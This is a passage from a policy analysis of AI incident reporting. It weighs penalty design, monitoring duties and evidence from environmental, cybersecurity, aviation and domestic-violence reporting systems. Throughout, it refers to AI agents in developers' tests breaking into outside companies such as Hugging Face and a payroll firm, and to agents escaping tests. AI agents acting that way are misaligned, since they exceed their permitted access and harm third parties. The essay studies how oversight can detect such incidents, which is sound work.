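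A company that was excused completely would no longer bear the cost of the harm and might do too much of the risky activity. They therefore prefer a high penalty that is reduced, but not to zero, if the company has done its duty. The reduced penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. If the payroll break-in caused $3 million of harm and the authority detects half of such incidents, a developer that had monitored, investigated and reported properly would pay $6 million. Its average payment across detected and undetected incidents would then equal the harm it caused.

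A law could require AI developers to keep logs of dangerous tests and search them for incidents within, say, a week. The authority could punish a failure to search even if it could not prove that anyone knew of an incident. But it would have to judge whether a search was adequate, which is difficult when methods of monitoring agents are changing quickly. Arlen and Kraakman argue that even a poorly specified duty to monitor will produce some monitoring, whereas strict liability for every offence may produce none. If the authority can't observe how hard a developer searched, it can look at how the incident came to light, whether the developer disclosed it and what the developer repaired.

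Employees may also stop telling their own managers. Wei and Heim report that fear of being identified and punished is a main reason individuals don't report incidents, and that it persists even in anonymous systems. This fear also affects reporting inside organisations when a government requires them to pass on reports that aren't anonymous. An engineer at the payroll developer might mention an open route to a colleague but leave it out of the company's incident log if she expected investigators to read the entry with her name on it. The developer would then find no record of the route, even if it searched honestly.

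### Why affected parties are different

The model fits affected parties badly because they usually commit no offence by staying silent. If S is zero, the condition for reporting becomes C < qC, which can never hold because q is at most 1. The model would then predict that affected parties never report, but Hugging Face told law enforcement about the July break-in within days.

The missing element is what an affected party gains from reporting, such as help in tracing the intruder, the trust of its customers or evidence for an insurance claim. The party reports if this gain, B, exceeds C(1 − q). If an inquiry would cost the payroll company $10 million and has a 25% chance of happening even without a report, the company needs to gain more than $7.5 million from reporting. If the inquiry would cost $1 million, the company needs to gain more than $750,000.

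An authority could penalize a company for not reporting a break-in, but that would punish the victim of someone else's test. It would do better to make an inquiry less burdensome by asking for a few log entries, postponing interviews and leaving the company's name out of the report. It could also offer something in return for reporting, such as promptly telling the company whose agent broke in, which Hugging Face could not establish by itself.

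Even a cheap and discreet inquiry takes away the affected party's choice of whether to investigate. Some companies may withhold reports just to keep control, and the model does not include that motive.

### Disclosure under the American environmental audit policy

Under its Audit Policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Researchers have used the policy to study whether pressure from regulators makes companies disclose more or less.

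Short and Toffel (2008) assembled a comprehensive data set on the policy for *Coerced Confessions* and found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them. The model predicts this if inspections make companies think the EPA is more likely to catch them. The finding also counts against the simple view that pressure from an authority makes companies stay silent.

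A separate study found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. It compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations in the 1999 and 2000 fiscal years with 551 that the EPA had caught. The choice of comparison group may partly explain why the findings differ. The EPA probably inspects companies more often if they are ones it catches, so the disclosing companies may not have been inspected more than the others, even if inspections had encouraged them to disclose.

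Neither result comes from an experiment. Regulators choose whom to inspect, and they may choose facilities with more problems. Those facilities would have more to disclose even if inspections did not change their willingness to disclose it.

The findings apply only partly to AI, because companies that disclosed came under less scrutiny, whereas a report to an AI board could lead to an investigation. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators treated a company's disclosure as a sign that it was policing itself well, and shifted enforcement towards other companies. The studies support raising the chance of discovery, but they don't test whether companies would have kept disclosing if each disclosure had led to an inspection.

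Large companies used the Audit Policy more than small ones, which is mildly encouraging for AI because the main developers are large. But companies used it more for violations of reporting requirements than for serious emissions or permit violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the policy was a bad deal for companies with significant violations, and that some may have disclosed minor ones to distract regulators. An AI authority could likewise receive many reports about small permission errors and none about a break-in.

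### Other reporting systems

Cybersecurity law provides evidence on reporting to an authority that can investigate. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. A fall in complaints would be surprising if the requirement had mainly led companies to hide breaches. But Kesari measured harm to consumers, not the share of breaches reported, so some companies may have hidden breaches while others improved their security.

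Companies used gaps in data breach reporting laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this gap. When the federal road safety regulator's requirements were vague, carmakers similarly denied that faults were defects or related to safety. One carmaker later recalled cars for the same fault it had disputed. An AI developer may therefore hide an incident by classifying it as a routine security fault. A clear definition of a reportable incident would do more to prevent this than a higher penalty for concealment.

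Removing the threat of punishment doesn't guarantee reports either. NASA runs a confidential system for reporting near misses on American railways, modelled on its aviation scheme. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, according to Wei and Heim, and some left because they thought it ineffective. They doubt that AI developers would be more willing, since competition discourages them from sharing information about their models. Denmark's air traffic controllers did report much more under a scheme that protected them, but the scheme also punished those who failed to report. An AI authority that gave up compulsory investigation could therefore lose the findings of those investigations without gaining many reports.

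### When police must act against a victim's wishes

Domestic violence law offers a closer parallel for affected parties. In the 1980s and 1990s, many American states passed laws requiring police to arrest a suspected abuser if they had good grounds, even if the victim objected. Victims who called the police to stop an attack could no longer count on them to do so without making an arrest.

Radha Iyengar's *Does the Certainty of Arrest Reduce Domestic Violence?* (2009) used FBI homicide records to compare changes in states that passed mandatory arrest laws with changes in other states. She found that the laws increased killings by intimate partners by more than half. She attributed this to victims calling the police less often, which left more violence to escalate. She also checked killings of other family members, where the victim is less often the person who would have called. Those killings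 appeared to fall, which fits her explanation.

In *Revisiting the Effect of Warrantless Domestic Violence Arrest Laws on Intimate Partner Homicides*, Chin and Cunningham (2019) disagree with Iyengar. They reviewed how Iyengar had classified the states' laws, which vary in whether they require an arrest, recommend it or leave it to the officer. After reclassifying some of the laws, they did not find that mandatory arrest increased killings, but they found fewer killings of spouses where the law let police decide whether to arrest without a warrant.

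The dispute shows that reclassifying a few states can change the result of such comparisons, because only a limited number of states changed their laws. Both studies also count killings rather than calls to the police. Even if Iyengar's original estimate were right, killings could have risen because some abusers retaliated after an arrest, with no change in how often victims called.

The results apply only weakly to companies. A victim of domestic violence may depend on the abuser for a home, fear for her life, or risk arrest herself if the police can't tell who started the fight. The payroll company risks losing customers and staff time, has lawyers to advise it, and may have a separate legal duty to report the theft of personal data. Safety investigators also don't arrest anyone. The studies show that a victim's loss of control is a plausible reason for silence, but an AI authority can't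 use them to estimate how many companies would stay silent.

### Evidence from AI

No authority has a rule requiring a safety investigation of every AI incident that developers report, so there is no direct evidence of how such a rule would affect reporting. The duties to report incidents are also recent.

The events of 2026 are at most weak evidence on whether compulsory investigation reduces reporting. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office, which found the account inadequate and demanded more information. Another developer could conclude that reporting attracts investigators. Yet companies disclosed many more incidents in September and October, when the Senate and the EU were asking questions, than in the spring, before these inquiries began. By then, companies were also searching their old records and journalists were finding incidents that the companies had not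 announced, so the increase does not show whether companies would have disclosed even more without the inquiries.

A useful measure of reporting is the share of independently discovered incidents that developers had already reported. It is better than a count of reports, which could rise if agents escaped more often or fall if developers secured their tests better. Suppose affected parties, evaluators and journalists discover 40 incidents in a year, and developers had already reported 30 of them. That suggests a reporting rate of about 75%. If the rate fell to 50% after a new board started work, the objection would look much stronger. The estimate would miss incidents that outsiders rarely notice, which are also the easiest to hide.

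Reporting rates can be measured, as they have been in aviation. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that people report 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft to the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency combines one main reporting system with at least ten others. An AI authority would also need reports from several independent sources to measure its own reporting rate.

To find out whether developers had stopped looking for incidents, the authority would need to know how many test runs they monitored, how many alerts they followed up and how many near misses they recorded. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm. The proportion may differ for AI, but a developer that reported several break-ins and no near misses would probably not be searching very hard. To study reporting by affected parties, researchers could ask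 the more than 100 organisations that OpenAI notified whether they told an authority and, if not, why.

A board's own rules could provide better evidence. If it had to investigate every incident that exposed more than 1,000 people's records, researchers could check whether suspiciously many reports gave a number just under 1,000. If it investigated a random sample of minor reports, they could check whether developers reported less often after an investigation than after a report that wasn't picked. Chance would decide which reports were investigated, so this would avoid the main weakness of the environmental studies. But there are only a handful of large developers, so it could take several years of reports to distinguish a real effect from luck.
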